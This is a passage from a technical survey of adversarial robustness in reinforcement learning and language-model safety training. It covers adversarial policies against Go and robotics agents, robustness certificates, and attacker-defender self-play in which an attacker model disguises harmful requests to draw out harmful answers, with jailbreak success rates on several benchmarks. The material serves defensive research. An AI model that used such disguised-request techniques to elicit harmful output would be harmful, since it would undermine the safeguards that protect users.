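The value of the game is 2, and the equilibrium courier takes the main road, which is the better one, only a third of the time. A courier who trains against an adversary that always blocks the side road learns to take the main road every time. This courier earns 6 in training but nothing against an adversary that blocks the main road.

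An agent that seemed robust can disappoint for three different reasons:

- The opponent lay outside $N$. An adversary with enough barriers for both roads holds even the equilibrium courier to 0.
- Training stopped short of equilibrium. A courier who tosses a coin can be held to 1.5, half a point below the value, by an adversary that the game allowed all along.
- The test was too weak. A tester who only ever blocks the side road records a return of 6 for the courier who always takes the main road, and misses an exploitability of 2.

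The first two reduce the return that the agent really gets, and their effects add up. If $N'$ is a larger set that contains every opponent the agent will meet in use, then

$$v - \min_{\nu \in N'} J(\pi,\nu) \;=\; e(\pi) \;+\; \Big[\min_{\nu \in N} J(\pi,\nu) - \min_{\nu \in N'} J(\pi,\nu)\Big]$$

A weak test changes neither term but hides both.

Nobody can compute $v$ for most large games, but it is known for symmetric games in which one player must win. Both players have the same options, so each wins half the time at equilibrium. If an opponent from $N$ wins 80 per cent of such games against the agent, the agent's exploitability is therefore at least 30 percentage points.

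### Adversarial policies in simulated robotics and Go

In 2020 Gleave and colleagues attacked agents that had learned simulated robot contests by self-play, which means training against copies of themselves. They froze each agent and used PPO to train a new opponent against it. The opponent could influence the agent only by moving its own robot. In a game where a runner tries to get past a blocker, a blocker trained this way won 86 per cent of episodes without standing up, while a normal blocker won 47 per cent.

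The runner and the normal blocker were therefore not at an equilibrium. The figures are not enough to calculate the runner's exploitability, because the game is asymmetric and its value is unknown. Perhaps a good enough blocker can stop any runner 86 per cent of the time, though that seems unlikely, since this blocker only lay on the ground.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *PATROL* that PPO gives an attacker little guidance about where the victim is weak. Several of them had published a stronger attack in 2021, which also rewards the adversary for changing the victim's actions as much as possible. The obvious defence is to retrain the victim against the adversary that beat it. The retrained victim beats that adversary, but an attacker can train a new one against it. Guo and colleagues repeated this exchange for ten rounds in a toy game, a robot contest, Pong and StarCraft II,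 and the two sides did not settle on a fixed pair of policies in any of them.

In work published in 2023, Wang and colleagues applied the same kind of attack to Go. Their adversary won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, a program trained by self-play, at settings where KataGo plays better than any human. It won by steering KataGo into positions that the program badly misjudged, though it was not good at Go in the ordinary sense. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help.

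If the players take each colour equally often, the equilibrium win rate in Go is 50%, so KataGo's exploitability was at least 47 percentage points. The adversary made only legal moves, so it was among the opponents that self-play is meant to cover. Training had therefore stopped far from equilibrium. Earlier matches against strong humans and other programs had not revealed this because those opponents were trying to play well rather than to find a specific weakness.

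KataGo remained vulnerable after training against the attack. In 2024 Tseng and colleagues tried three defences: training on positions constructed by hand, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network architecture. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a new adversary trained against the defended program. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably belonged to the same broad family as the old one, so the programs had apparently learned to handle particular examples but still made the same underlying misjudgement.

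### A defence that searches for the equilibrium

Guo and colleagues try to reach the equilibrium directly. Their method, PATROL, trains $K$ pairs of policies, with one policy for each side in every pair. In each round, it uses PPO to improve each policy against its strongest opponent among the $K$ candidates. At the end, all the candidates play each other, and the user keeps the strongest on each side.

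Their theorem is that the resulting pair $(\hat\pi,\hat\nu)$ satisfies

$$J(\pi,\hat\nu) - \epsilon \;\le\; J(\hat\pi,\hat\nu) \;\le\; J(\hat\pi,\nu) + \epsilon$$

for every $\pi$ and $\nu$, where $\epsilon$ is the error in the estimated returns. The left half implies that $J(\hat\pi,\hat\nu)$ is at least $v - \epsilon$, and the right half that no adversary can push the return more than $\epsilon$ below that. The agent's exploitability is therefore at most $2\epsilon$. Halving $\epsilon$ takes four times as many episodes.

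This would be the guarantee that adversarial training needs, but the proof has two gaps. First, it assumes that the strongest of the $K$ candidates is the strongest possible opponent. Guo and colleagues justify this by supposing that $K$ is large, but their experiments use $K = 2$. In matching pennies, for example, suppose every candidate on both sides always plays heads. The agent's strongest opponent in the population then also plays heads, so the measured distance from equilibrium is zero, even though an adversary could win every round by switching to tails.

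The second gap is that the proof uses an inequality that amounts to assuming the return is concave in the agent's policy, although the theorem is meant to cover games where it isn't. In such games PATROL can stop at a point that is best only among nearby choices, as it did in one of the paper's own test games. The first player chooses $x$ and the second chooses $y$, both between −50 and 50, and the first player wants a low payoff. Guo and colleagues give $x = 6$, $y = 0$ as the equilibrium and report that PATROL finds it. But when $y = 0$ the payoff is $x^3 - 9x^2$, which is −108 at $x = 6$ and −147,500 at $x = -50$.

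The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. Guo and colleagues trained agents for four robot contests, Pong and StarCraft II. In all six games, PATROL's opponents were harder for its agents to beat than opponents from self-play, as one would expect closer to equilibrium. They then froze each agent and trained new adversaries against it, using both PPO and the stronger attack of 2021. The new adversaries on average beat PATROL's agents less often than the training opponent had, whereas PPO adversaries beat self-play agents more often than the original opponent had. The two methods performed similarly in a sumo contest between four-legged robots, because an adversary has little room to attack in that game. On one contest, training took 41.5 hours with PATROL and 24 with self-play.

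These tests support the claim that PATROL is harder to exploit than self-play, but they don't establish a lower bound on its win rate, because the search for attacks may have missed stronger ones. Even an exact lower bound could be low. In the runner and blocker contest, PATROL's first player won only 24 per cent of games against PATROL's second player, so the first player's guaranteed win rate can't be higher than that. Guo and colleagues say that the bound varies from game to game and that their result does not carry over to turn-based games such as Go.

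### What a population of adversaries can cover

Training against many adversaries instead of one is a natural way to prepare for unfamiliar ones, and self-play programs often do better when they also face randomly chosen older versions of themselves. The benefit depends partly on what the agent maximises. Suppose the courier trains against two adversaries, one for each road, and meets them equally often. The average return is then 3 on the main road and 1.5 on the side road, so the courier learns to take the main road every time and has an exploitability of 2, the same as after training with a single adversary. Training against both adversaries helps only if the courier maximises the lower of its returns against the two, which leads to the equilibrium.

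An agent that does well against every member of a population also does well against any mixture of them. If the opponent draws member $k$ with probability $w_k$ before each run, then

$$\sum_k w_k\, J(\pi,\nu_k) \;\ge\; \min_k J(\pi,\nu_k)$$

Nothing similar holds for an opponent that behaves like none of the members, or that switches between them during a run.

In a finite game, a large enough population would cover every opponent. Against a fixed policy without memory, including every deterministic adversary is enough. With two moves in each state, there are 1,024 of them for ten states and about $10^{30}$ for a hundred. Any practical population is therefore a tiny sample, and its usefulness depends on how well the designer searches for new members. PATROL's results are consistent with this. With one pair of policies, its first player won 33 per cent of games against a self-play opponent.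 It won 42 per cent with two pairs and 44 per cent with three. Adding a third pair of the same kind helped little, and the results do not show whether a different kind of opponent would have found a weakness.

### Changes outside the perturbation set

Ordinary changes to an image can also fall outside the perturbation set for observation attacks if that set limits how much each pixel's value may change. Rotating a picture by a degree or two, for example, greatly alters some pixels at the edges of objects. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* tested agents for Atari games on images that were slightly brighter, blurred, rotated, shifted, compressed or seen from another angle. Making these changes requires no knowledge of the agent.

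The paper also measured how different the pictures look, using a metric designed to match human judgement. In the game JamesBond, changing the brightness and contrast removed 91 per cent of an ordinary agent's score at a visual distance of 0.011, while an attack computed specifically against that agent removed 45 per cent at a distance of 0.262. A small limit per pixel therefore poorly describes the changes a person would overlook.

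The paper's evidence that adversarial training makes agents worse at handling such changes is weaker than its conclusion suggests. At fixed settings in BankHeist and Pong, nearly every change made all the agents lose almost their entire score, however they had been trained. The experimenters used settings that had already made the ordinary agents fail, so the adversarially trained agents had little room to do worse. Blur was the exception, and it favoured adversarial training. In BankHeist, the agent trained with the penalty of Zhang and colleagues lost 0.3 per cent of its score under blur, while the ordinary agent lost 98 per cent.

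The evidence against adversarial training comes from a second experiment, which varied the strength of each change. Brightness shifts between about 3 and 20 barely affected the ordinary agent but made the adversarially trained agent's performance collapse. The paper suggests that training against fine-grained disturbances leaves agents vulnerable to coarse ones. Computed attacks mostly add fine detail to an image, whereas a brightness change affects broad areas. The measured spectra are consistent with this explanation, but the paper does not test it by training agents on coarse disturbances.

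A designer who expects such changes can add them to the perturbation set. The guarantee then covers those changes too, but the value of the game either stays the same or falls. In the courier example, it falls when the adversary may block both roads.

### Language models trained against a learned attacker

Recent work applies the same idea to language models. The attacker writes a prompt meant to draw out a harmful answer, the defender replies, and a reward model, which is another trained network, scores the exchange. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses one model for both roles. The attacker rewrites harmful requests to look innocent and harmless ones to look suspicious. The attacker also wins if the defender refuses a harmless request, since otherwise the defender could succeed by refusing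 everything.

Their theorem is that at a Nash equilibrium the defender answers every prompt safely. It assumes that the reward model gives every unsafe answer −1 and every safe answer at least 0, and that refusing always counts as safe. Suppose the defender answered some prompt unsafely at equilibrium. An attacker could reduce the defender's reward to −1 by always sending that prompt, so the defender's equilibrium reward could be no higher than −1. But the defender would get at least 0 by refusing every prompt, which contradicts the requirement that at equilibrium it cannot gain by changing its strategy.

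This argument assumes that the defender always gives the same answer to a given prompt, but language models usually sample their answers at random. Suppose the best reply to one harmful request is a refusal worth 0, and the best reply to another prompt is a helpful answer worth 1. If the defender answers the second prompt unsafely 40 per cent of the time, and an unsafe answer is worth $-1$, it still averages $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$ on that prompt. The attacker therefore sends only the first prompt, which holds the defender to 0. Because the second prompt is never sent, the unsafe answers do not lower the defender's payoff, and the pair is in equilibrium.

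*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap with a stricter equilibrium, called subgame perfect, in which the defender must give a best reply to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. If each prompt has some answer that scores at least 0, then every answer the defender might give also scores at least 0, because a best reply never uses an answer that scores less than another available one. The proof doesn't involve the attacker, so the theorem assumes most of what safety training has to achieve, namely that the defender has learned the best answer to every prompt.

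In both theorems, "safe" means only that the reward model gives a score of at least 0. If it gives a harmful answer such a score, the equilibrium defender may give that answer. Neither theorem shows that training reaches an equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues state. Wen and colleagues say that an exact equilibrium is generally intractable to compute for language models, and they approximate it by training separate attacker and defender models in alternation.

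The table gives results from Wen and colleagues for Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model. Each figure is the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Test | Original model | Liu and colleagues' method | Wen and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts, WildGuardTest | 36.5 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| Fixed prompts, WildJailbreak | 70.1 | 44.2 | 19.8 |
| Automatic rewriting, PAIR | 44.4 | 31.9 | 25.3 |
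| Automatic search, AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0 | 66.9 | 54.7 |
| Conversation over several turns, X-Teaming | 94.9 | 89.9 | 85.4 |

Both methods helped in every test, but they helped much less against attacks that adapt to the model. The rows use different requests and judges, so they are not strictly comparable. The lowest figures also come from tests in which Wen and colleagues used the same classifier as in training, and a defender may learn that classifier's blind spots. Liu and colleagues checked their own method for this problem and found that its gains persisted under other judges.

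The theorems cover the rewriting and search attacks, because each ends in a single prompt. When these attacks succeed, either training stopped short of equilibrium or the reward model and the test's judge disagree about what is harmful. The formal game consists of one prompt and one answer, so it excludes conversations that spread a request over several turns, even though Wen and colleagues adapted their system to such exchanges.

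Success against the training attacker again did not reliably carry over to other attackers. In the training runs of Liu and colleagues, the defender's rate of harmless answers levelled off near 100 per cent, but 37 per cent of the adversarial prompts in WildJailbreak still worked against their 14-billion-parameter model after training, down from 74 per cent before.

The evidence that the attacker needs to keep learning is mixed. Liu and colleagues found that WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 50.5 per cent of the time against a defender trained on a fixed set of attacks, and 37.2 per cent against one trained by their self-play method. Both defenders had the same supplementary training on ordinary conversation. An attacker trained against a frozen defender used one tactic in 86 per cent of its attacks, while no tactic made up more than 30 per cent in self-play. But when Wen and colleagues froze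 their attacker and trained only the defender, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 12.7 per cent of the time, compared with 19.8 per cent under their full method. That defender also refused more harmless requests, so in this experiment the learning attacker mainly helped to prevent excessive caution.

Measured robustness also depends on the number of attempts. In the conversation test, about 43 per cent of individual attempts succeeded against the model of Wen and colleagues, but 85.4 per cent of harmful requests got through at least once in ten attempts. A tester who tried each request once would have found only about half of the requests that got through in ten attempts.

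## What can be certified about a policy after training?

A certificate is a proven lower bound on a trained policy's return under every attack up to a stated size, and it holds however the policy was trained. Tests against particular attackers give only an upper bound on the policy's worst-case return. Useful certificates exist for short tasks with small perturbations to the observations, and for systems whose dynamics are known within stated limits. In a 2021 comparison on Atari games, agents trained with a sensitivity penalty had better certificates than adversarially trained agents, but the comparison used an early, weak form of adversarial training.

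### Certifying an action and certifying the return

An action certificate gives a radius around the true observation of one state within which no false observation changes the agent's action. A return certificate gives a lower bound on the total reward of a whole run. If the environment is deterministic and the radius at every state on a run is larger than the size of the attack, the attack changes none of the agent's actions, so the return stays the same.

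This argument fails if even one state on the run is weak. Suppose an agent earns a return of 10 on its undisturbed run, and an attacker may shift each reading by 0.03. Every state on the run has a radius above 0.03 except one, where it is 0.02. The wrong action there leads to a detour with a return of 7. A state on the detour has a radius of 0.01, and a wrong action there ends the run with a return of 2. The certificates along the original run do not cover this second weak state, because the undisturbed agent never visits it.

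The number of certified actions can also make a policy look worse than it is. In Pong, it hardly matters where the paddle moves while the ball is flying away. In *CROP*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) found that the certified radius was small at such moments and grew as the ball approached the agent. Many of the uncertified actions therefore came at moments when a mistake would have done little harm.

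### Policy smoothing

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the return directly. Their agent adds fresh, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every observation before choosing an action. The adversary adds its own change $\epsilon_t$ at each step $t$, within a budget for the whole run:

$$\sqrt{\sum_t \|\epsilon_t\|^2} \le B$$

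The adversary can choose each change after seeing everything so far, including the earlier noise, and can save its budget for critical moments.

Let $p$ be the probability of some outcome without an attack, such as a return of at least 100. Under any attack within the budget, the probability of that outcome is at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma\big)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The same formula was already known for image classifiers, where the attack simply shifts a normal distribution by up to $B$. During a run, however, the agent's actions reveal something about the noise, and the adversary can adapt its later changes to it. The observations then no longer follow a shifted normal distribution.

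Kumar and colleagues get around this by first showing that the adversary gains nothing by randomising. They then work backwards from the end of the run. Once the past is fixed, the worst case depends only on how much budget remains, not on the direction of the perturbation or how the adversary divides the budget between the current step and the next. They can therefore move the whole budget to the first observation without changing the bound. This leaves a single normal distribution shifted by $B$, as in the classifier case.

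No tighter bound than this one holds for all tasks. In a one-step game where the agent wins if its noisy reading falls below a threshold, an attack that shifts the reading by $B$ lowers the win rate exactly to the bound.

### A worked certificate

Take an invented agent that uses noise of $\sigma = 0.2$ and earns 0, 100 or 200 per run. Without an attack, it earns at least 100 in 99 per cent of runs and 200 in 90 per cent, so its average return is $99 + 90 = 189$. Against an attack of size $B = 0.2$, the certified return is

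$$100\,\Phi(2.33 - 1) + 100\,\Phi(1.28 - 1) \approx 91 + 61 = 152$$

In practice, the two probabilities are estimates from a sample of runs. With 10,000 runs and 95 per cent confidence, the inequality that Kumar and colleagues use for general returns lowers each estimate by 0.0136, which reduces the certified return to 142.

| Attack size $B$ | Certified return, exact probabilities | Certified return from 10,000 runs |
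|---|---|---|
| 0 | 189 | 186 |
| 0.1 | 175 | 169 |
| 0.2 | 152 | 142 |
| 0.4 | 86 | 71 |
| 0.6 | 29 | 19 |

Each budget covers the whole run, so a budget of 0.2 spread evenly over 200 steps changes each reading by only 0.014. An adversary that can change every reading by 0.05 has a total budget of $0.05\sqrt{200} \approx 0.71$, and the certified return against it is about 13, even with exact probabilities.

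Kumar and colleagues tested the method on two control tasks, the game Freeway, and a version of Pong that ends after one point. On one-point Pong and the cart-and-pole task, the smoothed agent's certified return was higher than an undefended agent's return under a practical attack. On a full game of Pong, the certificate was useless. The formula allows for a task in which one false reading ruins all later rewards, but in Pong each point is almost a fresh start. An adversary needs about 4.5 times the budget to do as much damage in each of 20 rounds as in one. The noise would have to grow by the same factor to keep the certificate, and the agent could not play with that much.

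*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) keeps the noisy policy but finds a lower bound on the mean return by optimisation rather than from the probability of each outcome.

### Searching the possible runs

CROP handles the example with the detour by exploring the states that an attack could lead to. It applies to agents that estimate a value for each action. For every action, it averages the network's estimate over many noisy copies of the observation, and the agent takes the action with the highest average. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the averages for the best and second-best actions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the action cannot change under any attack smaller than

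$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big[\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)\big]$$

With $q_1 = 0.8$, $q_2 = 0.6$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, this radius is about 0.03. More noise increases the first factor but usually brings the two averages closer together, so the best noise level depends on the game. Similar formulas give the attack sizes at which the third-best and lower-ranked actions become possible.

For a given attack size, the search starts from the first state and follows every action that the attack might cause, then does the same in each state it reaches. The certified return is the lowest return among these runs. In the earlier example, the search would reach the weak state on the detour, so the certified return would be 2. The search then raises the attack size to the next value at which a new action becomes possible and extends the tree of runs.

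The method needs a deterministic environment, and its result holds for only one starting state. The search can also take time exponential in the number of steps. With two possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are about a million runs. Wu and colleagues searched 200 steps in the Atari games but only 10 in a driving task and in cart-and-pole.

Another weakness is that confidence in the certificates can be very low when the adversary can attack many states. The experiments allow a 5 per cent chance of error for each state, and the paper's formula multiplies the resulting 95 per cent confidence levels together. If the adversary can attack 200 states, confidence in the whole certificate is $0.95^{200}$, or about 0.004 per cent. Wu and colleagues reply that real attackers can usually disturb only a few steps. Taking about three times as many noise samples per state would restore 95 per cent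 confidence in the whole certificate at the same precision.

CROP also has a faster certificate for the median return of an agent that adds noise once per step. If the attack at each step is at most a tenth of the noise level, then over 500 steps the median return under attack is at least the 1.3rd percentile of the return without an attack. Wu and colleagues warn that their proof does not cover an adversary that adapts during the run. The bound still holds against such an adversary, because a theorem by Kumar and colleagues covers that case and leads to the same formula.

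### Certificates for cautious objectives

A policy with a good average return can still fail disastrously on rare runs. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, therefore certify a lower bound on the exponential utility introduced earlier, in which a larger $\theta$ means more aversion to risk. They replace the set of attacks with a larger set, which contains all distributions of runs within a set distance of the undisturbed one. Finding the worst case over this larger set is a convex problem with two unknowns, which a standard solver can handle using sampled runs.

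To find the right distance, they assume that the adversary changes only the first observation. For a budget $\epsilon$ on the summed absolute changes, the total variation distance is then at most

$$2\,\Phi\Big(\frac{\epsilon}{2\sigma}\Big) - 1$$

The certificate does not really depend on this seemingly severe assumption, because the theorem of Kumar and colleagues implies the same limit when the adversary spreads its budget over the whole run.

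The experiments used a simulated moon landing with $\sigma = 0.05$, cart-and-pole with $\sigma = 0.2$, and a machine with wear measured from 0 to 10 with $\sigma = 0.5$. Agents trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified bounds than agents trained on the average return, especially against large attacks, even when the certificate was for the average return. In the moon landing, the certified average return rose as the training value of $\theta$ went from 0.3 to 0.7, then fell at 0.8. Li and colleagues use the machine to explain this pattern. A cautious agent repairs it earlier, so a false reading is less likely to change the decision, but needless repairs lower the return of an agent that is too cautious.

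The results for large attacks need care because the distance limit quickly approaches 1 as $\epsilon$ grows. With $\sigma = 0.05$, the limit is 0.68 at $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 0.997 at $\epsilon = 0.3$, and the tests go up to $\epsilon = 1$. When the limit is this close to 1, the bound is little more than the lowest return the noisy agent could get in an ordinary run. Cautious training aims to improve such bad runs, which may be another reason it helps most against large attacks.

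### Controllers with a built-in guarantee

*Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees within Neural Network Policies* (Donti, Roderick and colleagues, 2020) builds the guarantee into the controller instead of checking it afterwards. The method starts with a linear controller from robust control theory and a function $V$ that measures how far the system is from its target. In every state, it computes the set of actions that make $V$ shrink at a specified rate under the worst permitted disturbance. A neural network proposes an action, and if that action is outside the set, the controller takes the nearest action inside it.

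For example, let a one-variable system change at the rate $x + u + w$, where $u$ is the control and the disturbance $w$ is at most half the size of $x$. Take $V = x^2$ and require it to fall at a rate of at least $V$. At $x = 1$ the worst disturbance is 0.5, so the condition is

$$2\,(1 + u + 0.5) \le -1 \;\Rightarrow\; u \le -2$$

If the network proposes $-3$, the controller uses it, but if the network proposes $-1.5$, the controller uses $-2$ instead. The list of allowed actions is never empty because it always contains the linear controller's action. The system therefore stays stable even while the network is learning, which ordinary adversarial training does not ensure.

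Donti and colleagues compared such networks with RARL and with the linear robust controller on five simulated systems. Each cell gives the cost (lower is better) under ordinary conditions and then under a disturbance computed to harm that controller.

| System | Linear robust controller | RARL | Network with guarantee, trained with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, disturbance limit independent of control | 253 / 1,009 | 27 / unstable | 33 / 2,321 |
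| Synthetic, disturbance limit depends on control | 199 / 1,900 | 147 / unstable | 80 / 1,669 |
| Cart and pole | 10.2 / 42.2 | 8.3 / 41.2 | 8.4 / 16.3 |
| Quadcopter | 13.8 / 64.8 | 12.2 / 63.1 | 8.3 / 26.5 |
| Small power grid | 0.73 / 0.99 | 0.67 / 2.17 | 0.61 / 8.91 |

RARL failed on both synthetic systems, where the guaranteed controllers stayed stable. On the power grid, however, RARL's cost under attack was a quarter of the guaranteed network's. Stability means that the system returns to its target, but it does not tightly limit the cost along the way. RARL's stability on three systems was shown only in tests, and a worse disturbance may exist.

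The guarantee requires known limits on the dynamics. For the cart and the quadcopter, these limits hold only near the balanced position, so the experimenters started every run close to it. Such limits are much harder to specify for a legged robot that makes and breaks contact with the ground.

### Certificates for adversarially trained agents

Wu and colleagues certified agents from nine training methods, eight of them on the Atari games. On Freeway, Radial had the highest certified returns, followed by the two versions of SA-Reg, the penalty of Zhang and colleagues. Agents trained on attacked observations and agents trained on random noise came next. On Pong, the version of SA-Reg that uses convex relaxation did best, and the methods without a penalty had no clear order. The penalties' lead is not surprising, because they train the network for nearly the same property that an action certificate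 measures.

The adversarial training in this comparison applied a five-step gradient attack to half of the training frames. None of the nine methods trained the agent against a learned adversary, as RARL and ATLA do. If such training taught an agent to take a safer route, an action certificate would not reflect the improvement, but the search over runs could.

A policy can also have a high certificate because it largely ignores its input. On Freeway, the agents trained with Radial or SA-Reg lost no return even with noise of $\sigma = 4$, although pixel brightness runs only from 0 to 1. Their choices at that noise level probably depend very little on the image. An agent can still score well without using the image because the game mostly consists of moving up the screen.

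The gap between the certified return and the return under attack varies widely. On the Atari games, CROP's search certified a return equal to the return under attack over a wide range of attack sizes, so the attack was the worst possible and the certificate was exact. In other cases, agents with the same return under attack had very different certificates. Kumar and colleagues found that their smoothed agents earned much higher returns under attack than the certified returns. They could not tell whether the certificates were loose or the attacks were weak, because fresh noise at every step makes a smoothed agent hard to attack.

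For some disturbances, these certificates are useless in practice. Making an 84 by 84 pixel image 1 per cent brighter changes it by $0.01 \times 84 = 0.84$ in the $\ell_2$ norm, which policy smoothing uses, and the total over 100 frames is 8.4. Keeping $B/\sigma$ at 1 would then require noise with a standard deviation more than eight times the full brightness range. The observation certificates also do not cover forces on a robot's body or altered friction, though the guarantee of Donti and colleagues can, within its known limits. An opponent in Go alters neither the observations nor the dynamics, so none of these methods can define an attack size to certify against.
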